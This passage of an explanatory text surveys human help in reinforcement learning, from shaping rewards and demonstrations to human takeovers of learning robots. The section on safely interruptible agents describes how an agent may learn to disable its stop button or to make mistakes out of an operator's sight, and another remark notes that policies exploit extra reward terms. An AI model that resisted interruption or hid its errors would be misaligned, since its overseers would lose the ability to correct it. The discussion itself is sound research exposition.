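A person who steers exploration changes which experiences an agent has. She can also help the agent learn more from each one, for example by telling the program which situations are alike. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, had programmers do this by writing a similarity function σ, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for any two combinations of state and action. After each step, the program corrects the estimates for all similar combinations too:

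Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α σ(s, a, s̃, ã) δ

Here δ is the error Q-learning computes in its estimate for the step the agent took. In the corridor, the robot's first step from cell 4 into the dock normally raises only Q(4, right), to 0.5. If the person has set the similarity between going right from cell 4 and going right from cell 3 to 0.5, the same step also raises Q(3, right) to 0.25.

The task reward still defines the objective, and the human input should only help the agent learn faster. Q-learning can't converge to the best policy with every fixed similarity function, although Rosenfeld and colleagues state that it does. If someone declares left and right completely alike in every cell, both actions always receive the same corrections, so the robot never learns which is better.

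A person can also speed up learning by adding rewards, setting better starting values or recording demonstrations for the agent to learn from. Each of these changes the agent's estimates and therefore what it tries next, so their effects on learning speed and exploration are hard to separate in experiments.

### What counts as faster

Experimenters measure learning speed in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Suppose one agent has help and another learns alone, and each makes 500 attempts at a task. The table shows how often each succeeds.

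| Attempts | With help | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 50% | 5% |
| 101–200 | 60% | 20% |
| 201–300 | 65% | 60% |
| 301–400 | 70% | 85% |
| 401–500 | 70% | 90% |

The agent with help has far better early performance. It also reaches a 60% threshold sooner, but it would never reach an 80% threshold. Its cumulative performance is better, with 315 successes to 260, although the agent that learned alone has better final performance and would overtake it within 300 more attempts.

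In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, Karalus and Lindner (2021) measure learning speed with the optimality gap. They rescale performance so that a random agent scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, then average the shortfall from 1 over all of training. This gives a single number for speed, but it doesn't show whether the shortfall came early or late in training.

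These measures leave out both the person's time and the computer's. In one of Rosenfeld's experiments, an expert spent about 30 minutes on each kind of help for a simple football game. Plain Q-learning played 2,000 training games in 4.5 seconds, so it could have played about 800,000 in those 30 minutes. The expert's similarity function let the agent learn from fewer games, but 2,000 games took about 40 seconds because the program corrected many estimates after every step. On a real robot, where a single attempt may take minutes, half an hour of an expert's work could save more time than it takes.

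### Eight ways to use a trainer's approval

A TAMER agent learns quickly from a trainer, but it ignores any task reward and may stop improving too early. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) therefore tested eight ways for an ordinary reinforcement learner to use Ĥ, a TAMER agent's model of its trainer, after the trainer has left.

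Knox and Stone used the Mountain Car task again. The agent loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the top, so a better agent loses fewer points. The learner was Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that uses traces to pass credit back to earlier steps. Knox and Stone chose two of the models that 19 people had trained in the earlier study, a typical one and the best one. They tested each method in at least 30 runs of 500 attempts, and compared it with Sarsa(λ) alone on total reward over the run and average reward over the last 100 attempts.

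In the table, c is a constant, and the weight w and the probability p shrink by 2% after every attempt.

| Method | What the program does | Reward over all 500 attempts | Reward over the last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Learns from R + wĤ | Better | Better |
| 2. Extra feature | Adds Ĥ to the inputs from which it calculates Q | Worse | No improvement |
| 3. Starting values | Trains Q to approximate cĤ before learning begins | Not consistently better | Better |
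| 4. Q augmentation | Uses Q + cĤ to choose actions and to update Q | Better | Better |
| 5. Extra action | Adds the option "do what the TAMER agent would do" | Better only with the best trainer's model | No improvement |
| 6. Action biasing | Uses Q + wĤ to choose actions only | Best | Better |
| 7. Control sharing | Takes the TAMER agent's action with probability p | Second best | Better |
| 8. Potential | Adds c times the change in the highest Ĥ available | Little effect | Better, but barely so with one model |

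These results are for agents whose Q values started at about −120, a low estimate for a good policy. Sarsa(λ) alone did better over the whole run when its values started at 0, so Knox and Stone compared every method with that version. Agents with human help mostly did worse when their values started at 0, because trying an advised action lowers that action's estimate, which started too high.

The two best methods steer exploration by changing only what the agent does, and they sped up learning more than the methods that treated approval as a reward or an estimate of value. The potential had little effect, probably because a trainer's approval shows which action is better in a given situation but gives little information about which situations are good to be in. Knox and Stone add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about situations.

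The help also improved final performance, which is harder to explain as a gain in speed. When Knox and Stone gave Sarsa(λ) alone 1,000 attempts instead of 500, it still needed about 99 steps on average with low starting values and 103 with high ones. Nearly all the methods that had beaten it after 500 attempts had done better in those 500 than it did in 1,000, although the best possible policy was the same for all the agents.

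There are three reasons for caution about these results. Knox and Stone tried four to six values of each constant or starting weight and reported the best. The comparison leaves out the sessions in which people trained the TAMER agents. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over the 500 attempts than an agent that followed the model without learning further. The other methods helped only towards the end of the run.

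### Choosing the weight, and training during learning

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four most successful methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone in both tasks, on total and final reward. Q augmentation did so only in cart pole, where it earned significantly less than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best weight they tried.

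They concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects the choice of actions, and worse the more it changes the updates to Q. Yet researchers who combine human feedback with a task reward most often propose adding the two together, which changes the updates to Q.

In Mountain Car, the wrong weight can slow the agent's learning. Suppose the trainer's model predicts 1 for every good step. With a weight of 0.5, a good step earns −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the car still gains by finishing. With a weight of 2, it earns −1 + 2 = 1, and a car that can keep making approved steps does better by never reaching the top. If the weight shrinks by 2% per attempt, it takes 35 attempts to fall below 1, and the agent then has to unlearn what it learned in the meantime.

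Fading the weight at a fixed rate also assumes that the trainer has finished before the agent starts learning from the task reward. For their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone wanted a trainer to be able to step in at any time, so the program had to know where her feedback was recent. It describes each situation by a list of features f, such as closeness to various points on the hill, and keeps a trace e for each feature. The trace rises towards 1 when the trainer is active and the feature is present, and shrinks while she is not training. The weight on her model is then

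β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the features)

The fraction is an average of the traces, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. It might be 0.9 close to where she has just been training and 0.05 far away. With c at 100, the setting for action biasing in Mountain Car, her model would get a weight of 90 in the first case and 5 in the second. If she stops training for good, the weight falls towards 0 everywhere.

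Training sessions took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. This time the results included the agent's performance during training. Agents with a trainer did better than Sarsa(λ) alone in every condition. In cart pole, they earned almost twice as much reward even in the condition with the smallest advantage. Training at the start gave the best results over a whole run. A trainer who arrives late should build on what the agent already knows, because agents that had learned alone for 20 or 25 attempts before training did better afterwards than new agents in three of four comparisons, and about equally well in the fourth.

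This only demonstrates that the method can work. One author did all the training, with three runs per condition, which is too few for statistical significance. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes DQN-TAMER, a later version for neural networks. It trains a Q-learning agent and a TAMER agent in parallel and acts on a weighted average of their policies, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

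### Better starting values

Training Q to approximate Ĥ, the third method in the table, is a form of value initialization. The agent starts with values based on a person's opinion instead of zeros, then corrects them through experience. Suppose the trainer's model sets the initial value of every step right in the corridor to 0.5 and every step left to −0.5. These values are wrong, but they rank the actions correctly, so the robot walks straight to the dock on its first attempt.

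If the trainer swapped the directions for cell 3, the robot steps left there and then right again in cell 2. The estimates for these two steps shrink towards 0 but never fall to −0.5, so without random exploration the robot moves back and forth forever. A robot that started with zeros and chose at random between equal estimates would soon find the dock.

Demonstrations can supply starting values too. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) used a demonstration to prepare a TAMER agent for training. A trainer steered the agent once through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The program then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. TAMER started with that function as its model of the trainer.

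After the demonstration, the agent needed significantly less feedback to learn the shortest route, and less of that feedback was negative. When the agent ignored future human reward, the negative share fell from 82% to 70%. This matters for a physical robot because each punished action is a mistake that could cause damage. But an author trained all the agents, and the feedback count excludes the demonstration, which took at least 19 key presses. The task had no reward of its own, so the trainer set the objective and the demonstration made that objective quicker to teach.

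### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Many deep reinforcement learning agents store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random batches of it. If a task gives a reward only at the end, an untrained agent may fill its buffer with thousands of failures. Adding a recorded demonstration that reaches the goal gives the agent a success it can learn from as if the steps were its own. The agent can then learn to assign value to the states along the demonstrated route, working backwards from the goal, before it has ever reached the goal itself.

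Reinforcement learning from recorded demonstrations requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, since a person chose the actions. A demonstration shows the result of only one action in each state, so a neural network may give the other actions values that are far too high. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (Hester and colleagues, 2017) counters this with a penalty. For each demonstrated step, the program adds a margin to the value of every other action and penalizes the network if any then exceeds the value of the person's action. With a margin of 0.5, a value of 2 for the person's action and 1.8 for another, the penalty is 1.8 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.3.

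The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone, so that it starts with a reasonable policy. It then practises the task while the demonstrations stay permanently in its replay buffer. The task reward defines success, but a penalty favours the demonstrator's choices whether or not they earn the most reward. While the penalty applies, the demonstrator therefore slightly influences the agent's objective as well as its learning speed.

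A more recent method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), uses neither the penalty nor the separate first stage. It draws half of each batch from the recorded data and half from the agent's own experience. If the buffer holds a million steps, of which 2,500 come from demonstrations, a random batch of 256 would contain an average of 0.64 demonstrated steps, whereas RLPD puts 128 in every batch.

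*LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning (2025)* compares RLPD with newer kinds of help on simulated robot tasks. RLPD received 25 high-quality demonstrations and a reward only for success. Text2Reward had a language model write a detailed reward from a description of the task. The paper's own method had a language model choose places for the robot to move to, and it needed less practice than either of the others in most settings. As in Knox and Stone's experiments, steering the agent worked better than changing its reward. The comparison counts the robot's practice but not the work of recording the 25 demonstrations. Including that work would have made the other two methods look better relative to RLPD.

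### Feedback that says what was wrong

After negative feedback on one action, an agent with four possible actions still has three left to try. Karalus and Lindner let the trainer of a TAMER agent add an explanation to the feedback. The trainer can name a better action ("you should have turned left here") or a situation in which the same action would have been right ("going forward would have been good if you had been facing the goal").

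The program learns from two examples instead of one. It lowers its prediction for what the agent did and raises it for the alternative. It also adjusts the neural network so that its internal descriptions of the two cases differ more, which should make the cases easier to tell apart.

In tests on balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid, both kinds of explanation made the agent learn faster. The gain was largest early on and shrank as all the agents approached the best possible score. The agents never saw the task reward, which was used only to measure their progress. The trainer was a program that already knew how to do each task, so it could produce an explanation instantly. A person needs longer to think of a better action than to press "minus", so a fair test would compare the two kinds of feedback after equal amounts of the person's time.

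A written critique can be even more specific, but a program has to turn a comment such as "you braked too late" into states and actions before a robot can learn from it. Language models can use the text directly. For example, if a model scores 0 on an algebra problem, a teacher can write that it divided by a number that could be zero, which the score alone wouldn't show. The developer can then put the teacher's comment into the prompt, have the model try again, and train it to give the corrected answer without the comment. As with hints, the developer has to test the model without critiques to find out what it has learned.

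### Shaping rewards from language models

Writing a helpful extra reward used to require a programmer. Now a person can describe a task in words and have a language model write the code, though the results are uneven. *When LLM Reward Design Fails (2026)* compares agents with and without such rewards in 13 environments, measuring performance over the last 100 attempts.

In DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt raised success from 2.3% to 58.3%. In LavaGap, where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, a reward written this way reduced success from 64.4% to 38.2%. Letting the language model revise its reward after seeing how training went raised this to 54.4%, still below the result without an extra reward. In FourRooms, agents without extra rewards succeeded 27.2% of the time, more often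 than any of the agents with them.

The extra rewards helped most in tasks where an agent alone hardly ever succeeded. In ObstructedMaze, for example, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 7.4%. An agent that already succeeds much of the time gains less from a hint and can be hurt more by a misleading one. But a low starting success rate doesn't guarantee a large gain. In BlockedUnlockPickup, another hard task, no method succeeded more than 0.8% of the time.

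The results also varied widely between runs of the same method. The standard deviation was as high as 47.3 percentage points, which is only possible if some runs succeed almost every time and others almost never. A developer who tries a generated reward once may therefore learn little about whether it works. The weight matters here too, since a standard novelty bonus that the experimenters had not tuned made both versions of DoorKey harder to learn.

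If the language model supplied a potential instead of a bonus, the added reward would not change which policy is best, though a bad potential could still slow learning. This protection is also relevant when the learner is a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs (2026)* warns that every extra reward term gives the policy something new to exploit, and that a simple reward for success is harder to cheat.

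A language model that writes the whole reward helps set the objective, rather than just speeding up learning of a given task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks (2025)* presents LEARN-Opt, a system that takes a description of a task, writes candidate reward functions and creates the measure it uses to choose between them. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of earlier systems that needed more information. But without a fixed task reward, LEARN-Opt has to interpret what the person wants, and a misunderstanding could affect both the reward and the measure used to test it.

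### When help makes learning slower

People's ideas about a task can be as unreliable as a language model's. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked 32 computer science students with little experience of reinforcement learning to speed up a Q-learning agent. Each student wrote a shaping reward, a similarity function and an abstraction, which merges states so that the agent treats them as the same. They had 45 minutes for each. Half the students worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey on a grid, and half on a version of Super Mario. The researchers then combined each student's shaping reward and similarity function.

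In Pursuit, most of the help worked. The table shows the average number of steps needed to catch the prey, so lower is better.

| Help | During training | At the end | Agents that beat plain Q-learning during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 36.1 | – |
| Abstraction | 131.7 | 54.9 | 4 of 16 |
| Similarity | 110.1 | 33.0 | 14 of 16 |
| Reward shaping | 44.7 | 25.5 | 15 of 16 |
| Shaping and similarity | 37.3 | 28.6 | 14 of 16 |

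Abstraction made the average agent slightly better during training but much worse at the end, because an agent can't learn to act differently in states that the program has merged. Adding similarity to reward shaping also improved training but made the final result somewhat worse. A few students' input made their agents perform between 4 and 120 times worse than plain Q-learning.

In Mario, 71% of the students' agents failed to beat plain Q-learning either during training or at the end. These included 11 of the 16 agents with shaping rewards and 13 of the 16 with similarity functions. The average agent with a similarity function was ahead for the first 400 games and then fell behind. In Pursuit, most students had simply rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey. The equivalent in Mario is rewarding movement to the right, but an agent that only runs right will hit enemies and fall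 into gaps.

Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit. Mario is a more complicated game, each test took up to half a minute, and the students thought they could have done much better with more time. An expert who spent about two hours on a shaping reward for Mario produced an agent that learned faster, but he said his first or second attempt was the best and his rewards got worse the longer he worked on them. The expert on Pursuit likewise tried about a dozen shaping rewards and went back to the first. The students might therefore have gained more from greater experience than from extra time.

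The Pursuit expert's reward was also only about 10⁻²² points per step, compared with 1 point for catching the prey. A bonus that small can still decide between two actions whose estimates are both 0, but it is negligible next to anything the agent has learned from the real reward. This is an easy safeguard for a table of Q values that all start at zero, but a neural network's estimates are too imprecise for such a small difference to have any effect.

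## When a person takes over the controls

People write code and record most demonstrations before they know where a robot will go wrong. A person who watches the robot can instead wait for a mistake and take over the controls. This takeover, or intervention, gives the program a better action, a new situation to learn from and a sign that something was going wrong.

### Four readings of one takeover

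Suppose a robot arm is lowering a plug towards a socket, but the plug is a centimetre too far to the left. The robot is about to push down, which would jam the plug against the board. A person watching steers the arm to the right with a 3D mouse, a knob that she can push, pull and twist. She then lets go, and the robot pushes the plug in by itself.

The program can record where the arm was, what the robot was about to do, what the person did instead and when she took over. What the robot learns depends on which of these the program uses.

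| Reading of the takeover | What the program does | What the person influences |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Copies her move, or stores it as experience | The objective if the program copies her, learning speed if a task reward scores her move |
| Push towards useful states | Lets the robot practise from the aligned position | Exploration |
| Block on a dangerous action | Prevents the downward push | What the robot may try |
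| Evidence of bad behaviour | Penalises what the robot did before the takeover | The objective |

These readings of a takeover can conflict. If she steers clumsily, her move is poor data, but she may still have been right to step in. Blocking the push every time protects the plug, but the robot never learns that pushing there fails.

In interactive imitation learning, the agent learns to copy what the person does during a takeover. This addresses a weakness of ordinary demonstrations, which seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where every later move is also a mistake. Over 100 steps, it will make about 37 mistakes on average. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, it would average only one.

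DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, lets the robot act and asks an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. HG-DAgger, from 2018, lets the expert take over instead, which is more natural when a robot or car is moving. In both methods the objective is to match the expert's actions, so the robot also learns the expert's hesitations and detours.

### HIL-SERL, step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with a task reward. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

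1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises. The classifier gives it a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. In tasks with grasping, the robot also loses a little reward for using its gripper, so that it doesn't open and close it needlessly.
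4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over for a few steps. The program stores her actions in the demonstration buffer and also in a second buffer, which holds the robot's own experience.
5. The program trains the policy with RLPD, the off-policy method that draws half of each batch from each buffer.

Storing corrections twice gives them extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other buffer holds 30,000, the program draws each corrected step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

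People define the objective in the first step, when they choose the examples of success. Demonstrations and takeovers only help the robot reach it. If the operator steers the plug along an indirect route, the robot can still find a shorter one, which earns a higher return because of discounting. But if the classifier labels a plug resting on the socket as inserted, the robot may learn to leave it there, and the operator's corrections won't change what earns the reward.

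Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the value estimates too high and can destabilise training. One likely reason is that the training data then contains many successes from bad positions, which leads the neural network to overestimate how well the robot's own actions would work there.

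### What HIL-SERL achieved

In the experiments, the robots learned 12 separate skills across seven groups of tasks. The table shows half of these skills. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Skill | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation (%) | Success with HIL-SERL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Clipping a USB cable into place | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
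| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | 100 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all 12 skills, while imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. HIL-SERL's robots also finished faster, in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation.

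For ten of the skills, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which had the same number of attempts as the reinforcement learning agent and roughly the same number of takeovers. The comparison therefore nearly tests two uses of the same human input. Takeovers were much more useful as experience for an agent with its own reward than as actions to copy.

Further tests on three skills show where takeovers mattered. Without any human data, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials, assembled the dashboard in 0% and flipped the object in 100%. Nobody took over in the Jenga task, because the whip moves too fast for corrections, so its result is evidence for demonstrations and reinforcement learning, not for takeovers.

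The tests also included residual reinforcement learning, in which one policy copies demonstrations and a second learns adjustments to it. This method flipped the object in 97% of trials but never succeeded at either of the two assembly skills. Luo and colleagues attribute these failures to the first policy, which was too poor to build on.

The robots learned every skill from scratch and were not tested in unstructured surroundings. The results show that a robot can master a particular task at a particular workbench in a few hours, but not that it could do the same task in someone's kitchen.

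### When the takeover is the reward

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward solely on the person's decision to step in, which HIL-SERL doesn't treat as a judgement. The robot gets −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. RLIF trains with RLPD, as HIL-SERL does, but needs no success detector.

People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may brake hard just before a collision. A car trained to copy her learns to brake hard, while one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of that situation.

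But the robot with the plug now gets no reward for plugging it in. If it hovers above the board and the person waits, it earns 0, the highest possible score. She therefore has to step in when the robot wastes time as well as when it makes a mistake. If she always takes over just before the plug touches the socket, the robot learns to stay away from the socket. In HIL-SERL, the same habit would deprive the robot of practice, but it would still earn the reward for plugging in.

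Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors, each of which had one policy for steering the robot and a separate value function for judging it. A supervisor usually took over when its value function rated its own next action higher than the robot's by a set margin. The table shows results for the supervisors that were worst at steering, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

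| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Someone who steers badly but judges well can therefore teach a robot to do far better than she could. Her judgement does have to be good, since RLIF did worse when the experimenters made the supervisors' value function less accurate. The 75 for hopping is a reason for caution about the test itself, because takeovers at random times carry no information about the task. Something else, perhaps the robot's starting data, must have taught it part of the skill.

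With a real person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It reached 100% success after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success after seven rounds.

A theoretical result also favours RLIF over DAgger. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, a policy as good as the supervisor's judgement is worth 9, and her own steering is worth 6. RLIF then falls short of the best policy by at most 10 − 9 = 1 plus an error term, and DAgger by at most 10 − 6 = 4 plus a similar term. These are worst-case limits, so DAgger could still do better on a particular task. The proof also assumes that the supervisor times her takeovers by her judgement with a fixed rate of error, which may not hold if she is tired or nervous.

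Peng and colleagues introduced proxy value propagation in 2023. Their program assigns a value of 1 to the person's action and −1 to the action she overrode, then passes these values back to earlier steps without using a task reward. With γ at 0.9, the step that brought the plug to the wrong position gets a value of 0.9 once the robot has learned to move right from there. RLIF would have penalised that step. Both methods define the objective through takeovers, but they can identify different steps as the mistake.

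Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, compared several such methods on three robot tasks, which were pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. HACO, which also learns from takeovers without a task reward, succeeded in at most 6% of trials on any task. A version of proxy value propagation they had modified for tasks with a success reward succeeded in 100%, 32% and 34% of trials, respectively. Together with the RLIF experiments, these results suggest that takeovers can replace a success signal in some tasks, but that dropping the signal is risky when a detector is easy to build.

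### Interruptions that should not change the goal

Sometimes a person wants to stop a robot without teaching it anything. In a 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out when this is possible. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns more reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in.

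Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for sorting indoors, 1.5 for fetching a box from outside and 0 for an interrupted trip. If half its trips are interrupted, going outside earns 0.75 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner still wants it to fetch boxes in dry weather.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as part of the task. Without discounting, Q-learning's estimate for going outside then stays at 1.5, while Sarsa's falls to 0.75 because it counts the times the robot is forced to return. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. When its update needs a next action, the program draws one from the robot's own policy, even if a person imposed another. HIL-SERL's updates do the same, so a takeover doesn't in itself lower the estimated value of the step before it.

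The program also has to record the interruption correctly. If someone carries the robot indoors and the program logs this as the result of trying to fetch a box, Q-learning will also underestimate the value of fetching one.

The robot must also keep learning what happens when nobody stops it, so Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability that an interruption takes effect only slowly towards 1. If the robot ignores the nth interruption with probability 1/√n, it ignores about 19 of the first 100 and 199 of the first 10,000. This may be acceptable when the only risk is rain, but an arm that could injure someone should stop every time, even if it never learns what would have happened otherwise.

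An agent that loses reward when someone interrupts it may learn to prevent interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent disabling its stop button. RLIF creates this incentive because it is designed to penalise the behaviour that leads to takeovers. A robot arm at a workbench has almost no way to disable anything, but it could still avoid takeovers by making its mistakes where the operator can't see them.

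### Getting more out of each takeover

Most of the robot studies from 2026 start from HIL-SERL and try to reduce the number of takeovers it needs. One approach is to choose which recorded steps to learn from. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes E2HiL as estimating how much each step would change the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. Learning from a step that brings entropy close to zero early in training could stop the policy from exploring.

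*ReF-HIL* (2026) describes a method that instead shapes the robot's value estimates around the actions people chose, and tests it on five assembly and handling tasks.

Mo and colleagues treat each takeover as a preference comparison between the person's action and the one the robot proposed. Their program, OHP-RL, keeps the task reward but also pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. At the moment of a takeover, it sets a target strength for this pull using a Bradley-Terry formula that compares the Q values of the person's action and the robot's current one. If the person's action has a Q value of 0.8 and the robot's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the two values are equal, the target is 0.5. The program also learns to keep the pull close to 0 in situations where nobody took over.

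Because the pull doesn't disappear when the robot catches up, the person continues to influence how it does the task. This is useful when it matters how the robot succeeds. In the bell task, the robot should press from above, because a push from the side can tip the bell over. Without the preferences, it tended to make contact quickly and often moved sideways close to the bell. The takeovers therefore added pressing from above to the objective, which the success reward didn't include.

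OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of trials with the bell, 70% with the ball and 68% with the sandbag, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. Mo and colleagues don't say how many trials these percentages represent.

In one test of lower-quality takeovers, the operator in the sandbag task only moved the arm to a safe place instead of putting it back on course. The success rate fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which partly imitates the person's actions. A method that imitates the person less seems to lose less performance when the person only prevents harm.

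A takeover can also give the robot credit for its mistakes. Suppose the robot drifts off course, the person rescues it, and the attempt succeeds 30 steps after the drift began. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, ordinary updates can give the start of the drift a value of up to 0.98³⁰, or 0.55, even though the person had to correct the drift for the attempt to succeed.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove this undeserved credit. Their program, PACT, learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. If the estimate drops shortly before a takeover, the program marks those steps as suspect. If the value function then rates the robot's action above the person's, for example at 0.6 against 0.5, the program subtracts the difference of 0.1 from the training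 target for the last suspect step, and less for earlier ones. It also shifts the policy towards the person's action.

Across five tasks, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%.

It is less clear whether PACT made the value estimates more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with the discounted rewards the robot then received. On the suspect steps, HIL-SERL's estimates were too high by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's were too low by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's estimates were further off in four of the five tasks. But a person had rescued these attempts, so the rewards overstate what the robot could have achieved alone, and a lower estimate may be more accurate.

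### Automating the takeover

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a program do most of the taking over. Trained on successful and failed attempts, the program estimates how close the robot is to success on a scale from 0 to 1. To decide when to take over, it adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and multiplies the total by the remaining distance to success. A low estimate alone doesn't trigger a takeover, because the robot often passes through unpromising positions, for example while it adjusts its grip.

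Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 per step, and the robot has made no progress for three steps. Ignoring a discount for older steps, the shortfall is 0.06. If the estimate is 0.3, the risk is 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, but at 0.9 it is only 0.006, so the program allows longer stalls near the end. When the risk is high enough, the program searches its records of past takeovers for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a promising position that followed it.

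Deng and colleagues report 57% fewer human interventions than with HIL-SERL, meaning that the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. They also report 8.6% higher average success, a relative gain from 81% to 88%. They tested five tasks with 20 attempts each, so that is seven more successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be chance.

The follow-up study suggests that it may have been. Lin and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested UniIntervene again on a partly different set of five tasks, with 60 attempts at each. Its success rate only equalled HIL-SERL's, at 83.67%, but people still controlled fewer of the steps, 18.84% compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because UniIntervene's human-control figures for two of the tasks are the same as in the first paper and may come from the same training runs.

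UniIntervene++ reduced human control to 0.77% of steps and succeeded in 89.67% of attempts. It learns when to let the robot act alone, when to steer it back towards a demonstrated path and when to hand over to CodePolicy, a program that does the task with ready-made movements. It also regularly withholds help for a while to measure how well the robot performs alone.

People or programs were helping the robot during 56% of training steps, so it became independent more slowly than one might infer from the 0.77% figure. It never succeeded at either of the two tasks that the researchers tested without CodePolicy. CodePolicy therefore does much of the work that people once did during training, and the comparison doesn't count the time needed to prepare it.

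### How HIL-SERL fares in other laboratories

All these 2026 studies include HIL-SERL as a comparison, which gives a rough idea of how well its original results carry over.

| Study | Tasks | Average success with HIL-SERL (%) | Average success with the study's own new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 skills | 100 | – |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 81 | 88 |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 84 | 90 |
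| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 50 | 79 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 58 | 83 |

HIL-SERL did worse in every study by other researchers. The tasks, robots and operators differed, and people usually tune their own method more carefully than the one they want to beat. Even tasks with the same name can differ. HIL-SERL inserted a memory card in all 100 trials at Berkeley but in only 17 of 20 in Deng's study, where the card also had to lock into place.

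The evidence also comes from few groups. HIL-SERL and RLIF are from Berkeley. UniIntervene, UniIntervene++, E2HiL and PACT share a senior researcher, Ziwei Wang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. OHP-RL comes from a separate group in Guangzhou. Since each study tested its new method on its own tasks, these averages don't show which method is best.

The share of steps under human control also leaves out the time people spend watching. At 0.77%, an operator would steer for less than half a minute in an hour of training. But UniIntervene++ still relies on a person to step in when the robot becomes unsafe, so the operator may have to watch the whole hour.

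## Learning from the users of deployed language models

Someone has to watch a robot to correct it, but users of a chatbot or coding assistant already read the model's output and react to it as they use it. They click a thumbs-up, accept a line of suggested code, undo an edit or complain that this wasn't what they asked for. The developer can use any of these reactions to train the next version of the model.

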